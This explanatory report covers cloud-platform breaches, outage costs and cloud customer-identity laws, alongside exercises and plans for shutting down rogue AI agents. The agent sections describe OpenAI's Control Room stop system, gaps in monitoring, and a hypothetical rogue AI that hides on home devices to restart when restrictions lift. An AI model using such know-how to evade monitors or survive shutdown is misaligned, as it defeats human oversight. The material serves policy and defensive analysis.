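Cloud One is a shared platform on which the US Air Force runs applications for operations, personnel, logistics and maintenance. By 2024 the programme had moved 150 applications onto it, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition*. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into the platform (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*).

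Reuters' sources said that staff had found the intrusion within the previous month or so, during an upgrade. One said the hackers had used a software flaw but didn't identify it. ThreatRoundup's *Air Force’s Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026) adds that the breach delayed software updates and the transfer of more applications. Nightbridge's *Hackers Breach U.S. Air Force Cloud One Platform* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the intrusion to NBC News. Investigators haven't publicly established whether the hackers took any data.

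The Associated Press dated the break-in to early 2026 (Ferris, 2026, *Air Force Cloud One Breached Early 2026, Report Says*). If that is right, the hackers may have gone unnoticed for most of the year, even on a platform that the military considers important. The AP also reported that the breach didn't affect any classified or mission-critical systems (SecurityWeek, 2026, *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System*), so the platform seems to have contained at least some of the damage, unless investigators find more.

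There is no public evidence that the hackers broke into a hyperscaler's own control plane. Cloud One is a customer of commercial clouds and serves many military users. There are many more shared platforms like it than there are hyperscalers, and most have smaller security teams.

| Case | What intruders reached | What was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Mailboxes at 22 organisations | Almost any mailbox in Microsoft's business email service |
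| Entra ID, 2025 | Nothing known | Administrator rights at nearly every organisation using Entra |
| Azure API Management, November 2026 | Stored keys of an undisclosed number of customers | Entry to whatever systems those keys open |
| Entra Connect Health, November 2026 | Administrators' email addresses and organisations' details | More convincing phishing |
| Cloud One, 2026 | Unclear; no classified or mission-critical systems, according to the AP | Theft of personnel, logistics and tactical data |

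### Repairing a flaw once for everyone

Microsoft fixed the Entra ID flaw in three days and closed the API Management flaw one day after finding it. Organisations that run their own equipment are much slower. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that companies fully fixed only about 54% of known flaws in firewalls and other devices at the edge of their networks over the year. The median fix took 32 days, even though attackers often target these devices, as the FortiGate campaign showed.

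The comparison slightly favors Microsoft because it counts time only from when Microsoft learns of a flaw. The Entra Connect Health flaw was open for 119 days, ten of them after Microsoft discovered it. Still, once a central fix is in place, no customer is left with the old version, so attackers gain nothing by studying the fix.

However, a central repair doesn't by itself stop attackers from using keys they have already stolen. Microsoft warned customers that its API Management fix "does not automatically invalidate credentials" stolen earlier (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Azure Flaw Exposed Customers' API Secrets*). Each customer still has to replace its own keys, which is the slow part of the work. If 1,000 customers had lost keys and took as long to replace them as companies take to repair their firewalls, at least half would still be exposed a month later. An attacker with enough agents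 could try all 1,000 sets of keys on the first day. Providers could cancel exposed keys themselves, but this would break any customer's software that still relied on them.

Customers' own mistakes also seem to cause most ordinary cloud break-ins. In its *Cloud Threat Horizons* report for the second half of 2025, Google found that about 47% of the incidents it studied began with weak or missing credentials and about 29% with misconfigured systems. Google has an interest in this conclusion, but it is believable because a provider has many more customers who can make a mistake than control planes that can fail.

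Counting incidents, though, gives a stolen password at a bakery the same weight as a stolen Microsoft signing key. Such counts are a poor guide to the risk of thousands of victims in one day, which comes mainly from rare failures at the provider. The API Management flaw also doesn't fit neatly into either category, because attackers needed both Microsoft's error and customers who hadn't followed Microsoft's advice.

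### Estimates of the losses

Insurers' losses from these rare failures are hard to estimate. After the AWS outage of October 2025, the modelling firm CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million, even though the outage was over and AWS had published its exact times. The range is wide partly because many policies cover lost business only after a waiting period, often of eight hours or more, so small differences in when each customer recovered can determine whether an insurer pays at all.

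A longer outage would cost far more. *Cloud Down* (2018), a report by Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, estimated that businesses would lose $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion if one of the three largest cloud providers went offline in the United States for three to six days. Insurance would cover only about a fifth of the loss ($1.5 billion to $2.8 billion). Businesses depend on the cloud much more now than they did in 2018, so the same outage would probably cost more today.

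The three outages of 2025 all ended within 15 hours, so a loss on this scale would require a failure at least five times as long. An accident could cause a failure that long if it destroyed the provider's own recovery tools. A deliberate attack seems a more likely cause, because the attackers could delete backups or return after the first repair. The Lloyd's estimate covers only lost business and leaves out stolen data. The intruders in Microsoft's email system were after data, and they took it without causing an outage.

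## Exercises and plans for shutting agents down at scale

If AI agents spread through many companies' systems, a government might have to deliberately cause an outage to stop them. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise about this kind of decision four times in 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Infinite Potential*.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

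RAND designed the exercise for groups of 10 to 16 people, who spent two hours playing senior national security officials advising the US president. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and they didn't communicate with anyone.

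The players most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because their responses to China and to rogue agents would be incompatible. If China had launched it, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If rogue agents had launched it, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. Wrongly blaming China could therefore turn the United States against a country whose help it needed. The week of uncertainty in the scenario is realistic, since OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended.

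The players thought some measures made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. The government would have to rely on the owners and operators of the affected networks to find out what the agents were doing. The players wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, but they thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. They also didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first or how much harm their emergency measures would do. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications networks needed to coordinate a response.

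Cloud concentration might make some of this easier, because officials could contact three hyperscalers much faster than they could contact thousands of companies with their own servers. The exercise didn't test this, because all the players had government roles and nobody represented a cloud provider.

Many players in RAND's exercise thought an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about real attacks, because RAND's scenario assumed the agents were already everywhere. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would find missing in a crisis, though only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the same run. Agencies may also have made plans since 2025.

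### Three extreme options

Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, studied three ways the United States could act alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) finds none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses to the ground and might damage the electronics the AI runs on. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres might have similar protection. The pulses could also cripple the power grid, and other nuclear states might mistake them for a first strike.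 Vermeer concludes that this may not be viable.

A global internet shutdown would stop the agents from coordinating and spreading, but it would be very hard to achieve. Only 12 organisations run the domain name system's root servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States, but shutting those servers down would not be enough. Many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use network addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, though disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and the most important cables might disrupt most traffic. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the agents, and people would then have to remove them without using the internet.

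Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work, although they are still speculative. One type would copy itself across computers and use up the computing power the agents need. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the agents and delete them. Defenders could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue agents would have to steal most of the computing power they use. But an AI with enough freedom to beat the agents might also escape its owners' control.

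### Narrower shutdowns

Vermeer left local measures out of the study, but suggests that cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse if officials knew where the agents were. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) ranks possible shutdowns by severity. The mildest affect at most one data centre. More severe ones close groups of machines, cloud regions or networks, and the most severe cut off power and other critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require closing just two or three data centres, because agents that had spread beyond one would probably be in many.

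How much has to be shut down also depends on where the model runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used several companies' services and reached four cloud regions, but OpenAI could stop all of them because it ran the inference.

A shutdown can therefore be narrowest when agents use a model provider's service. If the provider can't tell which accounts are hostile, it can turn the model off for everyone while it investigates. To do this, it would need to know which model the agents were using, but not who sent them. Honest customers would have an outage like those of 3 September 2026, and the attacker could switch to another provider's model.

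If agents run an open-weight model on rented chips, no single company can stop them all. Suppose the agents are spread across cloud providers in proportion to each provider's share of cloud spending, and the three hyperscalers disconnect all of theirs. The other 39% would keep running. If they found enough spare machines to double every three days, they would return to their original number in about four days, because recovering from 39% takes log₂(1/0.39) = 1.36 doublings. If providers hosting 90% of the agents acted together, recovery would take about ten days. Victims could use that time to repair their systems, but the providers would need to keep finding agents.

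A cloud shutdown wouldn't affect inference on the attackers' own hardware, and they might be able to replace any staging machines they lost.

### What a shutdown would cost everyone else

The 10,000 simultaneous agents in the earlier example would use about $109,000 of inference an hour. Customers of the three hyperscalers spend about $46 million an hour, which is 61% of the $76 million spent on cloud infrastructure worldwide. Shutting down all three clouds to stop this attack would disconnect more than $400 of other people's computing for every dollar of the attacker's.

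The Lloyd's estimate of losses from a long outage works out at roughly $2.4 billion a day for one large provider in the United States, based on businesses' reliance on the cloud in 2018. A deliberate shutdown might also keep customers offline for much longer than officials intended. In October 2025, AWS fixed the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage lasted 14.5 hours. If a deliberate six-hour shutdown took proportionally as long to reverse, it would last about 33 hours and cost about $3.3 billion. One reason to rehearse a shutdown is that staff might then restart the systems faster.

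These figures don't include harm to patients, which would be worst where neighbouring hospitals all use the same provider. Banks could be unable to process payments, and customers could lose access to their accounts. A careful bank may keep a backup with a second provider, but a shutdown of several providers at once could disable both the main system and the backup.

Defenders would also lose tools, including any AI models they were running in the cloud to investigate the attack. An attacker who wanted disruption might deliberately provoke a shutdown, since the shutdown could do more damage than the agents.

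Officials could exempt hospitals and banks, but agents running in a hijacked hospital account would then be exempt too. Turning off only rented AI chips might be less harmful. Gartner's spending forecasts for inference and training machines add up to $42.3 billion for 2026, or about $4.8 million an hour, roughly 6% of cloud spending. Most databases and websites would keep working while the agents lost their inference. But the shutdown wouldn't affect chips that model providers own, and hospitals that depend on AI would still lose it.

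Providers could also stop customers from starting new machines. In the October 2025 outage, machines already running mostly stayed up, so a deliberate freeze might stop agents from spreading to new machines while leaving most services online. It would not affect an attacker who had already acquired enough machines. Public tests of either measure are hard to find.

### Whether leaders would order one

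Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. If so, backup supplies of food, medicine and power would indirectly reduce the danger from rogue AI.

Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and has a probability *p* of preventing harm worth *H*. It is worth ordering if *pH* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*. If the shutdown costs $3 billion and could prevent $30 billion of harm, leaders should order it once *p* exceeds 10%. If better backups reduce the cost to $1 billion, they should order it at just over 3%, which might let them act days earlier.

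But acting on weaker evidence means more false alarms. Leaders who always acted at a 3% chance of harm would order about 30 shutdowns for each one that prevented the harm. This could still be worthwhile on average, but the public might not tolerate so many unnecessary outages.

Gruetzemacher's argument is theoretical, and the RAND exercise gives it mixed support. The players worried about the side effects of their emergency measures and wanted more information about them, as the argument would predict. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward aggressive, even disruptive, action. Frightened leaders might therefore order a shutdown even without good backups. If so, backups would matter mainly because they reduce the harm a shutdown causes.

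The paper recommends different procedures for accidents and for AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, it proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. A breaker that fails should disconnect the system. For an AI that resists, people would authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they were confident it had worked. Only automatic measures are fast enough for a six-hour attack, but a false alarm could be disastrous if they controlled a whole power grid. They are better suited to a single account or data centre.

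Reopening is also risky. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI that hides pieces of itself on many home devices, along with a small program that restarts it when the news reports that restrictions are ending. This scenario is hypothetical and would take a lot of preparation. Human organisers of an attack can more simply keep a copy of the model on a disconnected drive and wait.

### Emergency stops inside companies

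AI companies have already built ways to stop their own agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the models being trained or tested, and can alert staff or pause a job directly. When a job next requests inference, the software checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions.

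If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it controls. Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers follow the same principle. Refusing by default is easier to accept for research than for a public cloud, where a false alarm could take a hospital offline instead of just delaying experiments. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

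The new system is one of the safeguards that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

A person or an automated system still has to decide to stop the job. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's staff must pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the actions that investigators recovered averaged about one every 11 seconds. At that rate, agents could take about three actions in 35 seconds, 160 in half an hour, and 1,800 in the five and a half hours OpenAI took to respond in July. OpenAI wants to make shutdowns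 fully automatic for severe problems.

Shutting agents down quickly doesn't help if monitoring misses the attack. Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. The system never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. The attacks may have been harder to detect than typical ones, but a competent attacker would also try to avoid detection.

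Some emergency stops are for companies that use agents rather than develop them. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch can stop one request, one agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. A company could use it to limit the damage from its own agents, but an outside attacker's agents wouldn't be registered with the kill switch.

Control Room works because OpenAI's research jobs have to get inference from OpenAI's computers. A stolen copy of a model running on someone else's chips doesn't, and neither does an open-weight model that an agent has installed on a compromised machine. Ordinary software that agents leave behind can keep running without a model, and stolen passwords work until their owners change them. Stopping the original agents is still useful because it prevents them from making more copies or adapting when defenders respond.

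Control over chips could cover more of these cases. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. This could stop a copied or open-weight model wherever it ran, but the countries with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate, and attackers could keep using older chips that don't require authorisation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a less drastic measure: governments would require companies that host and run models to secure their systems. This could make open-weight models harder to misuse on commercial hosts, though not on an attacker's own hardware.

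## Laws on identifying and cutting off cloud customers

A cloud provider's power to cut off a customer comes mainly from its contract with that customer. The standard terms the three hyperscalers published in 2025 gave them wide discretion. AWS could suspend an account as soon as it notified the customer if it determined that the account posed a security risk to anyone, might harm other customers or could be fraudulent. Microsoft promised reasonable notice unless it believed immediate suspension was necessary. Google gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use rules, but it could act at once if the activity might harm its network or other customers, or if it suspected that an outsider had got into the account.

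A six-hour attack would be over before a 24-hour warning expired, so Google would need one of its grounds for immediate suspension to stop it. Otherwise, providers' terms rarely prevent them from cutting off an attacker, because they can act on suspicion, without a court order. But the terms don't require providers to act or to look for attackers.

Few laws require cloud providers to search for attackers among their customers, and no general American law does. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, but a hosting company can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and fails to act quickly.

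### What governments can order

A court can order a provider to hand over records or disconnect a machine, but someone first has to identify the machine and persuade a judge. The US government can also impose sanctions, but these work poorly against customers who use false names, as Funnull's fraudulent accounts showed.

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Nobody has tested whether this power covers a cloud data centre. The officials in RAND's exercise would therefore have faced a legal question as well as a technical one, unless the providers agreed to shut down.

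### The American know-your-customer proposal

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The proposal came three years later from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that runs export controls. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024) justifies the checks on the grounds that attackers rent American machines, then move to new ones before officials can find out who they are.

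Under the proposal, a provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would verify the identity of foreign customers only, including any foreigner who controls a corporate customer or owns at least 25% of it. Each provider could choose how to verify them. BIS dropped a proposed check of national identity numbers after companies objected to the burden.

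Providers would keep these records for two years after an account closed or was last used. Each year, they would certify to the department that their checks were up to date and state how often they had failed to verify someone's identity. The proposal covers free trials, content delivery networks and proxy services as well as ordinary rented machines. Foreign resellers would have to run similar checks, and a provider would have 30 days to drop a reseller that didn't.

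Providers would also have to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. This duty covers only training, so an attacker who ran a downloaded open-weight model on rented chips would not trigger a report.

The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce, after an investigation, order providers to close or restrict the accounts of a particular foreign person, or of people in a particular country. The order would take effect 30 days after publication. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated company could be repeated 47 times in a row in that period, so the power would be useful mainly against resellers and groups that keep coming back.

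BIS has apparently never finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as proposed. The rule has also lost part of its legal basis, because the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers rested on Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Executive Order 13984 seems to be intact, because a March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists it among the measures against foreign cyberattacks and records only the revocation of 14110. The department could therefore still finish the part of the rule that requires the original identity checks. Until it does, American providers decide for themselves how much identifying information to ask customers for.

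### Objections to the checks

According to The Record, the White House put the checks in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy despite industry pressure, and the large providers then criticised them in a report that Amazon helped to lead. The report came from NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications. It concluded that the checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and would probably do more harm than good, according to The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order.

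Cost is one of the industry's complaints. BIS assumed that a manager would spend about 20 minutes on each new foreign account, at a cost of $39. That is 65% of the $60 that a customer with a $5-a-month server pays in the first year. BIS also assumed that each provider would open no more than 1,000 such accounts a year, which must be far too low for a hyperscaler. A provider that opened a million would pay $39 million, though it would surely automate most of the work. In response to earlier complaints about cost, BIS said that many providers already collect this information, and it offered exemptions to providers with good programmes against abuse.

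ITIF, a technology think tank, accepts the aim of the order in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but predicts that the checks would be ineffective and make American providers less competitive. If customers switched to foreign providers, American police would find it harder to reach any attackers among them. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, objected that the proposal does not account for how little some providers can learn about customers who buy through resellers.

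It is unclear whether the checks would stop attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen accounts, many of them dormant, and attackers who abandon accounts before anyone can investigate. The institute's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* argues that checking people at sign-up costs a lot for the risk it removes. It recommends that providers watch for risk throughout an account's life and work together in a consortium, an option that the BIS proposal also allows.

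Suppose a provider opens a million accounts a year, of which 100 belong to attackers, and its identity check flags 90% of the attackers but also 1% of honest customers. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers, or 111 for each attacker. Because almost everyone flagged would be honest, the provider could not refuse them all, but it could limit how many machines they rent at first and then judge them by what they do.

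Identity records are useful even if they don't keep attackers out, which is the best reply to the critics. BIS wanted them partly so that police could trace an attacker afterwards. The records could also help a provider cut off an attacker faster, since a provider that catches one account can look for others with the same payment card or IP address. An attacker who stole each account separately would leave fewer such links.

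### Privacy and the Stored Communications Act

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, supported the proposal's goal but argued that part of the proposal was illegal. The Stored Communications Act generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before a provider hands over customer records. Under the proposal, providers would have sent such records to the Commerce Department automatically in their reports on AI training. The group also argued that the definition of a dangerous model was so broad that it could cover almost any large model.

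The revocation of order 14110 has made this objection less urgent, but the privacy objections apply to the identity checks too. Americans might have to send providers a passport or birth certificate to show that they aren't foreign. The centre warned that providers would keep copies to protect themselves in an audit, and that the people exposed would include journalists and dissidents. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* adds that governments could demand the stored data and attackers could try to steal it. An attacker who stole proof of identity from one provider might use it to pass the check at another.

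BIS would limit access to the records to employees who need them, but that doesn't help if an intruder gets in as one of those employees. The centre suggests that providers destroy the documents promptly after verifying a customer, which seems better. Police could still get a name and address, but a thief would find much less to steal.

The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers can give the government, but it lets them share customer records with other companies, though not the contents of messages. American law would therefore allow a consortium to warn its members about an attacker's payment details within minutes. European data-protection law might be more restrictive.

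### Limits on renting chips to China

Separate American rules cover who may rent AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy.

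The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority to require licences for such access and to punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators McCormick and Wyden had introduced a Senate version the previous December. At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the legislation as still moving through Congress. A think tank brief, IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

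In June, two members of the House introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). The bill could remove some of the legal doubt about sharing customer records with the government, depending on its final wording.

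BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already providing this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

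The rule is meant to keep advanced computing from companies in those countries, so it would stop a cyberattack only by coincidence. The 10,000 simultaneous agents in the earlier example might need 1,600 chips, about twice the threshold, but 1,000 agents would need only 160. A criminal group could also rent through a company based elsewhere, since the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered and on what the supplier knows. The rule may still help indirectly, because data-centre operators now have a reason to find out who owns their largest customers.

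### Compute providers as overseers

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed going further by requiring companies that rent out AI chips to verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing, report high-risk customers to the government, and suspend access when the government orders it. The government would adjust the threshold as AI develops. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over export controls, since a provider can switch off rented chips at any time, while sold chips are hard to take back.

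*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and others, proposes that cloud providers secure the models and data on their machines, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, verify what those customers are doing, and enforce the rules by restricting or ending access.

Both proposals are poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks because they target companies that develop the most advanced models, whose workloads cost at least about 60,000 times as much as a $168 attack. A threshold based on the number of chips might work better against attackers. Since an open-weight model with a trillion parameters needs at least seven data-centre chips, a provider could verify the identity of anyone who asks for a whole eight-chip server. Most people who rent a small web server would not need to prove their identity. But attackers could use a smaller model, or pay a model provider for inference instead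 of renting chips.

Resellers make the cloud market harder to oversee, because a government might have to supervise hundreds of small companies as well as a few large ones. BIS estimated that its proposal would affect about 25 American providers if they all sold directly to customers, but as many as 1,837 companies if resellers were included. The higher figure is an upper limit because it counts every telecommunications reseller in the country.

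Spending limits and alerts about sudden changes in use are more likely to work against stolen accounts than identity checks are. American law has limited reach over providers abroad, and the BIS proposal does not count even the foreign subsidiaries of American companies as American providers. Egan and Heim acknowledged that their scheme would need other countries to join.

### Identity checks in China

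China already requires cloud providers to identify their customers, which the United States has only proposed. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, makes companies obtain a customer's real identity before providing cloud services, server hosting, content delivery or proxies, and refuse anyone who won't give it. The requirement covers both Chinese and foreign customers, so providers don't have to first work out who is foreign. Providers must also recheck suspicious accounts, and can restrict or suspend them.

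This should make it harder to rent a machine anonymously from Alibaba than from many Western hosts. Public figures on whether it has reduced attacks from Chinese clouds are hard to find, and attackers using stolen or borrowed accounts would still get past it. Even when the provider knows who the attacker is, a foreign victim would usually need help from the Chinese authorities to find out, and so may gain little. The system also has the drawback that American civil-liberties groups fear, since Chinese law requires network companies to help the police and security services.

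### Large providers as a risk in themselves

European financial regulators worry instead that a cloud provider's failure can cause a bank to fail. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to plan how they would leave a provider. It also lets regulators designate the technology companies on which the sector most depends. The criteria include how many important institutions use a company and how easily they could replace it. These criteria are a closer measure of how many victims one failure could affect than a company's share of cloud spending.

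In November 2025, the regulators designated 19 companies, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial companies to stop using a provider, although moving a large bank to another cloud could cause serious disruption.

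Britain's regime for critical third parties also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates the companies it covers, and regulators can then make those companies test their services against severe disruption, report incidents and follow directions. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any companies, even though the AWS outage of October 2025 had affected British banks. A parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to designate the main cloud and AI providers by the end of 2026.

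Testing and faster recovery would help with an attack on a control plane as well as with an accident. But both regimes protect only the financial sector, so a hospital benefits only if the provider makes the same improvements for everyone. NIS2, the EU's broader cybersecurity directive, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours, but neither it nor the two financial regimes require providers to check who is renting their machines.

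| Rule | Status | Attackers who rent | Failures of the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own terms | In force | Yes, if the provider notices and chooses to act | No |
| US identity checks under order 13984 | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finished | Foreign customers who use their own accounts | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026; still in Congress in July | Only users of export-controlled technology | No |
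| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Only large users based in embargoed countries | No |
| Chinese identity checks | In force | Yes, unless they steal or borrow an account | No |
| DORA | In force, with 19 companies designated | No | Yes, for finance |
| UK critical third parties regime | In force, with nobody designated by January 2026 | No | Yes, for finance |

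Nothing in the table applies to an attacker who runs an open-weight model on privately owned chips and sends the traffic through hijacked televisions. Most of it also doesn't apply to an attacker who works entirely from stolen accounts, although a provider's terms would let the provider suspend those accounts once it noticed the theft.
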